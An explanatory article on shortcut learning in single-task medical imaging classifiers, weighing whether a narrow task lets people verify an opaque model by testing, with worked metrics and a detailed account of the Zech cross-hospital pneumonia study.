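# Shortcut learning in single-task medical imaging AI: does a narrow task make an opaque model checkable?

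## What a single-task imaging model is and how it comes to use a shortcut

Shortcut learning is the tendency of neural networks to use a feature that merely accompanies the right answer in their training data. A network trained to recognise cows may respond to grass, since most photographs of cows have grass in them, and then miss a cow on a beach. Networks that read medical images may likewise respond to a hospital's marker, a trace of the scanner or a sign of treatment instead of the disease. This weakness bears on the claim, common in medicine and AI safety, that people can rely on a system with a narrow task, even if nobody can read its workings, because they can check its answers from outside.

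Most of the systems at issue are image classifiers, which take an image, such as a chest X-ray, and return a number between 0 and 1 for each condition on a short fixed list. Users read the number as the probability that the patient has the condition. Such a model is narrow because it gives one kind of answer about one kind of image. It is also opaque because inspecting its millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the network, does not reveal which property of the image led to the answer.

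### Training and testing

A classifier learns from images, each labelled with whether the patient had the condition. Much of the research on chest X-rays draws on a few public collections. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) examines four: MIMIC-CXR (377,110 images, from Boston), CheXpert (224,316, from Stanford), PadChest (160,868, from Spain) and ChestX-ray14 (112,120, from Maryland). Labelling that many images by hand is impractical, so the compilers mostly used software to extract labels from radiologists' existing reports.

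Such software often mishandles denials and expressions of doubt. In one report that Rafferty and Rajan reproduce, the radiologist concluded "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" (consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), but the software labelled the X-ray as pneumonia. The label also usually covers a whole examination, even if one of its images does not show the finding. The network therefore learns to predict what the software extracted from the report, including its mistakes.

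In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used a fairly typical training recipe. They took 93,203 PadChest images, resized them to 512 by 512 pixels, kept the labels for five conditions and set aside a fifth of the images for testing. They started with DenseNet-121, a network already trained to classify everyday photographs, and retrained only its last block of layers and the final step that produces the answer.

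Training repeats one cycle many times. The network receives a batch of images, 32 in this case, and outputs probabilities. A formula called the loss then compares these outputs with the labels. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for each label is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. An algorithm then works out which direction of change in each adjustable parameter would lower the loss, and shifts the parameter slightly in that direction. Sourget and colleagues allowed at most 250 passes through the training images and stopped earlier if ten passes brought no real improvement.

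The images set aside then serve as a test. The test is internal if they come from the hospitals that supplied the training images. An external test uses images from other hospitals.

### What the scores measure

In an invented example, a model is tested on 100 chest X-rays and outputs either 0.67 or 0.05 for each. Doctors treat 0.67 as a flag for pneumonia.

| | Flagged (0.67) | Not flagged (0.05) | Total |
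|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No pneumonia | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 20%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, 16 of 20 or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model does not flag, 72 of 80 or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, 16 of 24 or 67%.

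All of these except prevalence depend on where doctors set the threshold for a flag, but the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that the model scores a random ill patient above a random patient without the disease, with ties counting half. The table gives 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The ill patient scores higher in 1,152 pairs, ties in 416 and scores lower in 32, so the AUC is (1,152 + 208) / 1,600 = 0.85. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0. According to *G4 & the balanced metric family*, the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, recommends the AUC as the main endpoint of studies in which several readers assess the same cases.

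A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match the observed frequency of disease. This model is well calibrated, since 16 of 24 is 67% and 4 of 76 is about 5%. But calibration can fail even when the AUC doesn't change. If the model is used in a clinic where only 20 in 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it flags 16 patients with pneumonia and 98 without it. Its output for each flagged patient is still 0.67, though only 14% of them have the disease.

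These figures don't depend on how the model reached its answers. Suppose staff used a portable bedside X-ray machine for the 24 flagged patients, who were too ill to get up, and for no one else, and that the model responds only to the word "PORTABLE" in the corner of the image. Every figure in the table would be the same.

### Shortcuts and confounders

In his essay *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, John Zech, a co-author of an early study of pneumonia models, uses "finding" only for a feature that the disease itself causes, such as the dark line of a fracture. A shortcut is a feature, such as the word "PORTABLE" on an X-ray, that predicts the label in the data at hand without being a sign of the disease.

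Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, define shortcuts more formally. They separate the input features that are relevant to the intended task from those that are not. Any correlation between an irrelevant feature and the label is spurious, however strong it is, and a shortcut occurs when a model relies on that correlation. A collection of images can contain a spurious correlation that a given model does not use, so finding a marker in the images does not show whether the model relies on it.

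Whether a feature of an image is relevant depends on the task. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of exam questions about medical images, notes that a chest tube may be the finding a question asks for. A model that checks the position of tubes should respond to the tube, but a model that looks for the disease the tube treats should not.

A confounder is a variable linked both to the image's appearance and to the chance of disease. In the bedside example, the confounder is how ill the patient is. Severely ill patients are more likely to be imaged in bed with a portable machine, which changes the image, and they are also more likely to have pneumonia. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, draw the confounder as a variable with one arrow to the disease and another to a second property. The disease and the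 second property both affect the image. Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the shortcut feature itself, a usage Steinmann and colleagues advise against.

Some shortcuts are consequences of the disease and need no common cause. For example, doctors insert a chest drain to treat a collapsed lung. Steinmann and colleagues point out that one can often predict a cause from its consequence, but only until somebody intervenes on the consequence. With the drain, the prediction fails for any patient who has not been treated yet.

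### Where the cues in medical images come from

*Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) sorts confounders in medical images into those that belong to the patient (age, sex, anatomy) and those that belong to the surroundings (devices, tags, imaging equipment). Regrouping them by the event that put them into the image helps when judging a test, because that event determines where they will appear again.

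Some cues come from how the image is made. Scanners differ in their detectors and exposure settings, technicians place metal markers to show left and right, and software sharpens, shrinks and compresses the result. Rafferty and Rajan note that each public collection was resized and contrast-adjusted in its own way, which left characteristic patterns of brightness. Using a single machine does not remove the problem. Photoacoustic imaging forms images from the sound that tissue gives off under laser light, and *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* describes how the sensors wear and the software changes over time. If researchers scan all the patients first and all the healthy volunteers afterwards, the age of the sensor predicts the label.

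Other cues come from what staff did to the patient. Drains, breathing tubes and heart monitor cables show up on X-rays, and the ink dermatologists draw around suspicious moles shows up in photographs of skin. Rafferty and Rajan mention pacemakers in CheXpert, which can stand in for chronic heart disease. These cues are awkward because they are medically meaningful. They follow from a diagnosis somebody has already made, so a model that uses them reproduces that diagnosis.

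The remaining cues come from who was imaged and where: the ward, the urgency of the examination, and the patient's age, sex and race. If one hospital treats far more pneumonia than another, any trace of the hospital in an image predicts pneumonia in a collection that pools the two. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020) points out that a similar problem can arise within a single hospital, because staff may use a different imaging procedure for sicker patients. Some of these cues are invisible to people, so a radiologist looking through the images would not find them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which networks predicted patients' race from several kinds of medical image where human experts could not perceive it.

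The groups overlap. The word "PORTABLE" comes from the making of the image, but it predicts disease only because of who lies in bed.

### Why training picks up any predictive feature

The loss depends only on the output and the label, not on why a feature and a label go together. In the invented test set, a model that outputs the prevalence of 0.20 for every image has an average loss of 0.50. A model that responds only to "PORTABLE", with outputs of 0.67 and 0.05, has an average loss of 0.31. Training reinforces this response just as it would reinforce a response to consolidated lung that reduced the loss by the same amount.

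Networks often learn a shortcut even when real signs of disease are also there to learn. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which gathered examples from vision, language and game-playing under one name, argues that networks learn whichever solution is easiest. The architecture, training data, loss and optimisation algorithm together determine which solution that is, according to the paper. Cross-entropy loss makes shortcuts more likely because it encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor. When most outputs are already nearly right, little loss remains to push the parameters towards anything harder.

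Later work has made parts of this precise. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a two-layer network whose inputs are strings of d values, each +1 or −1. The correct label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match, so neither value is useful without the other. The third value equals the label in all but a small share λ of the examples. The paper proves that if λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, standard training yields a network whose accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the third value agrees with the label and to 0% where it disagrees. This happens even with roughly as many examples as would be enough to learn the true rule if the third value carried no information. The weight on the third value grows exponentially at the start of training, so the network already classifies most examples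 confidently, and its learning has slowed, before it can learn the true rule.

The proof applies to strings of plus and minus ones, which are very different from X-rays, and it requires a nearly perfect correlation. With a weaker correlation, LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut. The order of learning, with the shortcut first, seems to be the robust part of the result. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a matching pattern in real data, where shortcut features predicted the label less well than the intended features but were more "available", meaning closer to the patterns a network learns fastest.

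More data might look like the remedy. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a reason to expect that it helps only up to a point. They treat learning as a search for the rule with the lowest total cost

L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the number of extra bits per label that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. Invented numbers show the effect. Let a shortcut have L = 100 and D = 0.2, and let a rule that uses signs of disease have L = 1,100 and D = 0.1. Below 10,000 examples the shortcut is cheaper, and above that the signs of disease win. Now add a third rule, which uses the signs of disease but also works out which hospital an image came from and adjusts its answer to that hospital's patients. It is complicated (L = 6,100) and slightly more accurate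 (D = 0.05), and beyond 100,000 examples it becomes the cheapest of all. It may then fail at a hospital it has never met. Marty and colleagues checked the theory on handwritten digits to which they had added misleading colours and watermarks, and the networks' choice of features followed the predicted sequence. Nobody knows where the two thresholds lie for a collection of chest X-rays.

### Why a shortcut is not ordinary overfitting

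Overfitting is an older and better-known failure than shortcut learning. An overfitted network has learned chance details of its training images, so it does badly on new images from the same source. Developers detect this by setting aside a fifth of the images before training and testing the network on them afterwards.

Testing a model on randomly held-out images does not catch a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the experimenters changed the positions, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026) explain in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI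 models* that a random split preserves the same biases in the training and held-out sets. If pneumonia is more common in bedside X-rays in the training images, it is also more common in them in the held-out images, so a model that relies on this shortcut still scores well.

According to Geirhos and colleagues, testing a model on data that differ systematically from its training data exposes shortcuts. An external test, which uses images from other hospitals, can do this only if the correlation behind the shortcut changes between hospitals. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those created by how the data were collected. A hospital's own marker is an example of the second kind, and it no longer helps a model predict disease when the images come from elsewhere. But the association between portable X-rays and disease would probably carry over to a new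 hospital, as Zech observes, because doctors in most hospitals order a portable X-ray when a patient is too sick to leave the bed. A model that relied on this association could pass an external test and still give doctors little information beyond what they had when they ordered the X-ray.

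## Theory: the argument that a narrow task makes an opaque model checkable

According to the narrowness argument, people can check an opaque model without examining its inner workings if its task is narrow. They run images with known answers through the model, count its mistakes and decide whether that number is acceptable. A general-purpose chatbot is much harder to check this way, because users can ask it for anything and many requests have no agreed right answer.

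In its strongest form, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The model can give only a few different answers, so people can work out beforehand what each kind of mistake would lead to.
2. Every test case has a known right answer.
3. The test cases represent the patients and images that the model will meet in use.
4. Conditions stay as they were during the test, or people notice when they change and test again.
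5. Therefore the error rate in the test is a good estimate of the error rate in use, whatever happens inside the model.

The conclusion follows from the premises, apart from sampling error, which shrinks as the test set grows. It follows even for a model that responds only to the word "PORTABLE", as long as later patients resemble the test patients. A defender of the argument can therefore accept that models use shortcuts. The dispute is about whether the premises are true of medical imaging, and whether people can tell when they are not.

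A narrow task limits the number of possible answers and makes it easier to get correct answers to test against, though those that software extracts from old reports are less reliable than they look. It does much less to make the test cases representative or keep conditions stable, because both depend on hospitals, machines and patients.

### Who makes the argument

*AI and the path to envelopment* (Robbins, 2019) gives the fullest version of this argument. In robotics, an envelope is the space a robot can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the word more broadly, for surroundings that people build to suit a simple machine. A dishwasher works well because it is a closed box arranged around one task, whereas a humanoid robot at the sink might mistake a tablet computer for a plate.

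Robbins takes Floridi's idea of enveloping, which explained when machines succeed, and uses it to say when they are acceptable. Robbins argues that an opaque machine is acceptable if people know its training data, inputs, outputs, function and boundaries (the range of situations it will face) and constrain its use accordingly. The main example is software that classifies moles. People know that it takes pictures of moles, learned from many such pictures and answers "malignant" or "not malignant". They do not know how it decides, but given the rest, Robbins writes, "an explanation is not needed". Robbins counts machines that analyse X-rays among those that people have already enveloped.

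Another of Robbins's examples, software that checks emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, shows most clearly why a short list of outputs helps. The software answers only yes or no, and either answer can be right or wrong, so there are four cases. A correct yes may save a life, and a false yes may send an ambulance for nothing. A correct no changes nothing. A false no is the worst case, but Robbins argues that it leaves the caller no worse off than if the software did not exist. Nobody could list every case for a robot that decided the order in which a hospital treats incoming patients, because it could face too many situations.

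The argument that a false no leaves the patient no worse off assumes that the operator pays as much attention as before. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that people who supervise automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely. A radiologist who looks less carefully because the software found nothing may miss a case they would otherwise have caught, which leaves the patient worse off.

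Robbins argues that a well-defined task lets people know what success would be, so that they can measure it. He does not claim that envelopment shows that a machine works, since an enveloped machine may be "spectacularly bad" at its task.

In medicine, the argument usually favours validation over explanation. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made this case in a 2021 article, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, quotes their call for rigorous validation "across as many diverse and distinct populations as possible". Ghassemi and colleagues also want evidence that patients' health improves and that marginalised groups do not bear a disproportionate share of the harm. Holm calls this position the Validation View, on which a clinician is justified in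 using a device's output if the device has passed medicine's safety and reliability tests for drugs and devices. Its supporters point out that doctors prescribe some drugs because randomised trials showed that they work, even though decades of research have not explained how.

Supporters of validation also argue that explanations are a poor substitute. A common kind of explanation tool draws a heat map over the image to mark the areas that most influenced the model's output. The map does not show which features of an area had that influence, and Holm warns that doctors are likely to assume they were the features they would have looked for themselves. The tool also produces its explanation after the model has made its prediction, so the explanation may not match what the model computed. *To explain or not to explain?*, which discusses software that advises clinicians, cites experimental evidence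 that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* finds that many of these tools are unstable and may add to the uncertainty.

Holm nevertheless thinks validation is sometimes not enough, because doctors and patients are supposed to decide together. Suppose an opaque system recommends that a patient with breast cancer have both breasts removed. A doctor who cannot explain why this is better than the alternatives cannot give the patient what she needs to make an informed choice. Holm's objection assumes the system is accurate, so it does not challenge the argument that a narrow task makes a model checkable. It also applies more strongly to treatment recommendations than to a flag for pneumonia.

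In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) write that a system may be "internally opaque yet externally verifiable for a narrow deployment". The fallacy is to treat understanding how a model works as the decisive condition for using it. Societies license surgeons based on examinations, supervised practice and results, without a theory of what happens in a surgeon's brain. Konrad and colleagues apply "narrow" to the deployment instead of the model because performance can change sharply between similar tasks. In a field experiment they cite, AI helped management consultants with many tasks, but on one complex task it made them 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution.

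Behavioural tests are necessary in this scheme but not sufficient, since a model may pass them and then drift after release. Permission should cover one specific use, and somebody independent should be able to check the outputs. There should be monitoring, a responsible party, a way for affected people to object and a procedure for withdrawing the system. Each of these six conditions scores 1 if present and 0 if not, and the overall score is the lowest of the six, so a single missing condition is enough to withhold permission.

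In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger of uncontrollable AI comes from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence. A narrow system lacks the generality, because developers train it for one task or a small set and must retrain it for any other. The chapter *Engineering the future* therefore lists systems that are "capable but narrow and very controllable" among the least problematic. Aguirre adds that tools are neither inherently safe nor inherently unsafe, and contrasts a chainsaw with a pet tiger. For systems that act with some autonomy, he calls for guarantees that give both the probability of an event and a reason to believe that figure. A test of a diagnostic model can supply a probability, but the narrowness argument depends on whether it can also supply the reason.

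### Three things people may want to verify

Average performance is a model's accuracy over all the patients it will be used on. Local performance is its accuracy within each hospital, on each scanner and in each group of patients. Feature reliance concerns whether the model bases its answer on signs of disease.

Let f be the model, X an image, Y its correct label and ℓ a measure of error, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Average performance is measured by the expected error E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], and local performance by E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | A = a] for every value a of some property A, such as the hospital. One way to probe feature reliance, which is not an error rate, is to change an image without changing the disease, for instance by erasing the word "PORTABLE", and see whether the model's answer changes. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges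 for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such comparisons contrastive evaluations.

A model that succeeds on one of these counts can still fail on another. Its average performance can be good even if it fails for a small group of patients. It can do well at every hospital tested by using a shortcut that works at all of them. And its output can depend only on the lung region of the image and still often be wrong.

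The argument made by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam depends on local performance, since they ask for validation in many populations. Robbins's argument does too, since Robbins wants people to know what data a model was trained on, partly so that they don't use a mole classifier on dark skin if it learned mostly from fair skin. Konrad and colleagues' argument depends on good performance within the authorised use and continuing evidence that it lasts. Aguirre's ranking is about control and requires none of the three, although a guarantee for a diagnostic model would need at least a trustworthy figure for average performance.

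None of these authors makes feature reliance a general condition for use. Konrad and colleagues come closest, because they accept that evidence about a model's internal mechanism can separate real competence from spurious correlation, which is the distinction that matters with shortcuts.

In a hospital where nothing changes, the argument does not depend on which features the model uses, because performance figures are enough to predict the error rate. But there must be some reason to expect the same figures at a different hospital. Reliance on signs of disease would be one, because consolidated lung, unlike a label in the corner of an image, is a sign of illness everywhere. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) likewise treats opacity as a problem insofar as it may prevent people from ensuring that a model generalises or from making good decisions with it.

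### A short list of answers and an enormous range of images

Limiting a model to two possible answers does not reduce the number of possible images it has to classify. A small greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, each with one of 256 brightness levels, so there are 256^50,176 possible images, a number with 120,836 digits. Nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them.

This calculation rules out checking a narrow model case by case, but not testing it on a sample. Almost all of the possible images are speckle that no X-ray machine would produce. A random sample of real patients gives a fair estimate of the error rate however many images are possible, just as a poll of a few thousand voters works about as well in a large country as in a small one.

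The objection is stronger when it concerns what real images contain. Robbins writes that we have "a very clear understanding of the inputs" of the mole classifier, because it accepts only pictures of moles. But a picture of a mole may also show surgical ink. D'Amour and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Winkler and others of a network that relied strongly on the ink around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. So people can know exactly what type of input a model takes without knowing which part of it the model uses.

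Robbins and Aguirre both use AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as an example of an acceptable narrow system. Go differs from medicine in its inputs, its risks and how outputs can be checked. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so the input contains nothing from outside the game. AlphaGo's output is always a legal move and harms nobody, whereas the answer "no pneumonia" can be harmless or deadly, depending on the patient. Konrad and colleagues class the rules of a game as a formal verifier, which settles whether an output is acceptable. A diagnosis needs what they call empirical verifiers, such as clinical trials and monitoring, which yield only probabilities.

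A narrow output is easy to mark right or wrong, but it gives almost no clue to how the model arrived at it. A radiologist who reports pneumonia describes which part of the lung looks abnormal, so a colleague can look there and disagree. A classifier returns only a score, such as 0.67, with no location to check.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model answers 3,000 independent test cases without a mistake. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. A model with a higher error rate would make at least one mistake more than 95% of the time, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n tests without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

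The bound holds only for the population the testers sampled, and it is much looser for any part of that population. If 2% of the 3,000 patients have the disease, the record covers only 60 ill patients, and the model could still miss up to 5% of ill patients. To lower that bound to 0.1%, the testers would need 3,000 ill patients, and therefore about 150,000 patients in all.

Suppose 30 of the 3,000 patients came from a mobile clinic. For patients like them, the upper bound on the error rate is about 10%. If a new service draws half its patients from mobile clinics, its overall error rate could be about 5%, fifty times the 0.1% bound for the full test group, and still be consistent with the test results. The test gives no bound for kinds of patients it didn't include.

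Verifying local performance therefore takes many patients. Five types of scanner, four age bands and two sexes make 40 groups. If each group had 30 ill patients and the model missed none of them, testers could put an upper bound of about 10% on the miss rate in each group. At a prevalence of 2%, that would take around 60,000 patients, even if they were spread evenly across the groups. Real imaging models miss some cases, so establishing the same bound for them would take more patients.

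### Models with equal scores that behave differently

A test may also fail to distinguish between models that will behave differently later. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good scores on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They compare this with a system of equations that has many solutions because it has more unknowns than equations. The training images and the test don't determine which features the model uses, so the features depend on incidental choices, such as the random numbers from which training starts.

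Underspecification is a different problem from the ink. A doctor who circles a mole may know things that the photograph does not show, so a model has to use the ink to get the best possible score. In an underspecified case, a model that relied on signs of disease would score just as well as one that used a shortcut, but nothing in the procedure ensures that the trained model relies on those signs.

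D'Amour and colleagues tested for this with a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the eye. They adapted a pretrained network to the task ten times, changing only the random starting values. They then compared the ten models on a standard test set of 3,712 cases and on 287 cases from a camera type absent from the training data. The models' AUCs varied more on the new camera, and the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the models were calibrated almost identically on each of the four familiar camera types but markedly differently on the new one.

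The same team found a much larger effect in everyday photographs. They trained a network 50 times, and its accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Their evidence from a classifier of skin conditions was weaker. Accuracy on some skin types varied more between models than overall accuracy did, but the variation looked systematic for only one of the four types they examined (p = 0.03). They call these results exploratory.

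In the retina experiment, the models' scores spread more widely but did not collapse, and the features that the models used were not identified. Still, if developers retrain a model and the new version matches the old one on the standard test, a hospital with an unusual camera has to test again, because the new version may not work as well there.

### Why safety engineers do not rely on testing alone

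Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb: if a system has run for n hours without failing, and people know nothing else about it, it has about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. By the same reasoning, a model that has answered 3,000 cases correctly has only about an even chance of answering the next 3,000 without a mistake. The target for airliners is far stricter, at no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Establishing this by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and more than a century even with 1,000 copies running at once.

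Regulators can nevertheless certify airliners because engineers don't rely on testing alone. They also examine the system's design and construction, which gives them confidence that it contains few or no faults. If they are 95% confident that it has none, then n hours of testing without a failure support a forecast of about 10n more hours without one. Developers of an opaque model cannot find faults by reading its parameters, so they lack this source of confidence. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, such prior confidence is difficult to establish for systems built by machine learning.

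A diagnostic model does not need a billion safe hours. Bloomfield and Rushby associate weak assurance with a failure rate of about one in 1,000 and modest assurance with one in a million. Even one in 1,000 is hard to establish by testing, because the testers must draw cases at random from the actual pattern of use, reproduce the real environment and judge every answer correctly, and the future must resemble the past. The narrowness argument has similar premises. Bloomfield and Rushby write that typical benchmarks and tests of AI systems do not amount to statistically valid testing.

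### How defenders can reply

Bloomfield and Rushby themselves supply part of a defence. They argue that people can anticipate the hazards of a system built for a specific function, such as analysing medical images, from its function and setting. Some of these systems pose no immediate, frequent danger to life, so modest confidence may be enough, and valid statistical tests could provide it if their assumptions hold.

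Engineers can also confine a system to an "operational design domain", a defined set of conditions outside which it must disengage. A retina model might reject photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera. This protects against changes that somebody records, but it does little about an ageing sensor or a gradual change in the kinds of patients doctors send for scans.

Underspecification is also less damaging to this argument than it first appears. D'Amour and colleagues found the differences between their retina models by comparing answers on photographs from another camera, without interpreting any parameters. They recommend that developers test explicitly for every required behaviour that the standard test does not guarantee.

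A narrow task is an advantage here because far fewer things might change for a retina model than for a chatbot. But people have to list those things, and they can't see some of the cues in medical images. How often they leave out the one that matters is an empirical question.

Another defence is that a ban on opacity would rule out too much, including drugs with unknown mechanisms and the judgement of experienced doctors. Both parallels are imperfect. A drug's action in the body does not depend on the brand of the scanner, and a surgeon who moves to another hospital has enough general knowledge of bodies and machines not to mistake a label in the corner of an image for a symptom. A classifier has only what it learned from its training images, so it can rely on the scanner brand or the label. Konrad and colleagues can accept these differences because they are comparing the institutions that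 supervise experts, not claiming that models resemble people.

They also doubt that inspecting a model's internals would be enough to check it. In a clinical study they cite, researchers found a gap of 53 percentage points between the hazards detectable in a model's internal representations and those reflected in its output. Even when researchers can read the information inside a model, that information does not necessarily lead to the right answer. Critics of the narrowness argument therefore cannot assume that inspection would work when testing does not.

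### What would count for and against the argument

If an ordinary test of a model's answers exposes a shortcut before anyone relies on the model, checking from outside has worked, so finding a shortcut is not in itself evidence against the narrowness argument. "Ordinary" needs to be defined in advance, because any failure looks easy to catch once people know about it. A fair definition covers the tests a careful developer would run without suspecting a particular shortcut: an internal test, an external test at several hospitals, and separate results by age, sex and scanner type.

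| Finding | Bearing on the narrowness argument |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tests expose the failure before use | Supports it |
| Only a test designed for that particular shortcut exposes the failure | Supports a weaker version, in which people can check for the failures they think of |
| The model passes ordinary tests and then fails on patients within its intended use | Counts against it |
| Only an inspection of the model's workings exposes the failure | Counts strongly against it |
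| The model uses a shortcut, but its error rate in each hospital and patient group stays where the tests put it | Supports it for average and local performance, not for feature reliance |
| Broader models are equally easy to check on the same task | Suggests that narrowness is not what makes a model checkable |

One well-documented case in which checking missed a model's flaw refutes the claim that a narrow task guarantees a checkable model, but many such misses might not refute the weaker claim that a narrow task makes checking easier. To settle the weaker claim, people would have to check narrow and broad models on the same images, with the same effort, and compare the results.

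## Comparisons across hospitals: pneumonia models and technicians' metal markers

Testing a model on patients from other hospitals should expose any reliance on one hospital's own marker. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran what they believed was the first such test of neural networks that read X-rays. They rebuilt CheXNet, a well-known pneumonia model whose published scores were based on images from the same source as its training images, and tested it on patients from elsewhere.

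### Three hospital systems and five comparisons

The team gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems, which differed in their patients and in how pneumonia labels came about.

| Source | X-rays | Pneumonia | Patients | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1.2% | Not reported, probably many outpatients | Software with handwritten rules |
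| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% | Mostly inpatients X-rayed in bed | Software trained on 405 hand-labelled reports |
| Indiana University Network for Patient Care | 3,807 | 1.0% | Outpatients | People who read the reports |

Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They held back a fifth of the patients at each of these two hospitals for internal tests. For the pneumonia models, they used the Indiana images only for external testing.

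| Trained on | Internal AUC | External AUC | Statistically significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai) | Yes |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 (Indiana) | No |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH) | Yes |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 (Indiana) | No |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) | Yes |

All five external scores were lower than the internal ones, and three of the drops were larger than chance would easily explain. The pooled model had the best internal score and the largest drop.

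Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled model there runs from 0.745 to 0.885, and a modest drop in either of the other two models could have gone unnoticed. The hospitals' labels also differed. At Mount Sinai, the software counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist had explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. Some of the drop in performance between NIH and Mount Sinai may therefore come from this difference in definition.

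The pooled model also did better at Indiana than either single-hospital model, though the confidence intervals overlap. A doctor there choosing among the three would still have had reason to pick it. The problem was that its internal score was far higher than its score at Indiana.

### Ranking patients by hospital alone

The pooled model had an AUC of 0.931 on the mixed test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images in that set and 0.733 on the NIH images. A model can have a higher AUC on a mixture than on either part because the AUC compares pairs of patients, and many pairs in a mixture contain patients from different hospitals.

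Consider a rule that ignores the images and simply ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. The mixed test set had 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 22,062 NIH images. Applying the prevalences of 34.2% and 1.2% gives roughly these counts:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 2,869 | 5,519 |
| NIH | 265 | 21,797 |
| Total | 3,134 | 27,316 |

Mount Sinai supplies 91.54% of the images with pneumonia, and NIH supplies 79.80% of those without. Now draw one image from each column at random. The rule ranks the pair correctly if the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, which has a probability of 0.9154 × 0.7980 = 0.7305. If both come from the same hospital, they tie, which has a probability of 0.2524. Ties count half, so

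AUC = 0.7305 + 0.2524 / 2 = 0.857.

Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 from the actual test labels. The small difference arises because the prevalences above are rounded and describe each hospital's whole collection. The study's accuracy figures imply that about 36% of Mount Sinai's test images had the pneumonia label, and the same calculation gives 0.860 with that share.

This rule, which uses no medical information from the image, has a higher AUC than either single-hospital network had on its own hospital's patients. It also accounts for most of the pooled model's score. Ranking all Mount Sinai images above all NIH images, and using the pooled model only to order the images within each hospital, would give an AUC of about 0.93, the same as the pooled model's own.

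That match does not prove the model worked this way, because Mount Sinai's patients were sicker and a model that used only signs of disease would also rank many of them higher. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned that NIH images rarely show pneumonia, yet it scored 0.862 on the mixed test set. Training on images from both hospitals raised the score to 0.931 but hardly changed performance within either one.

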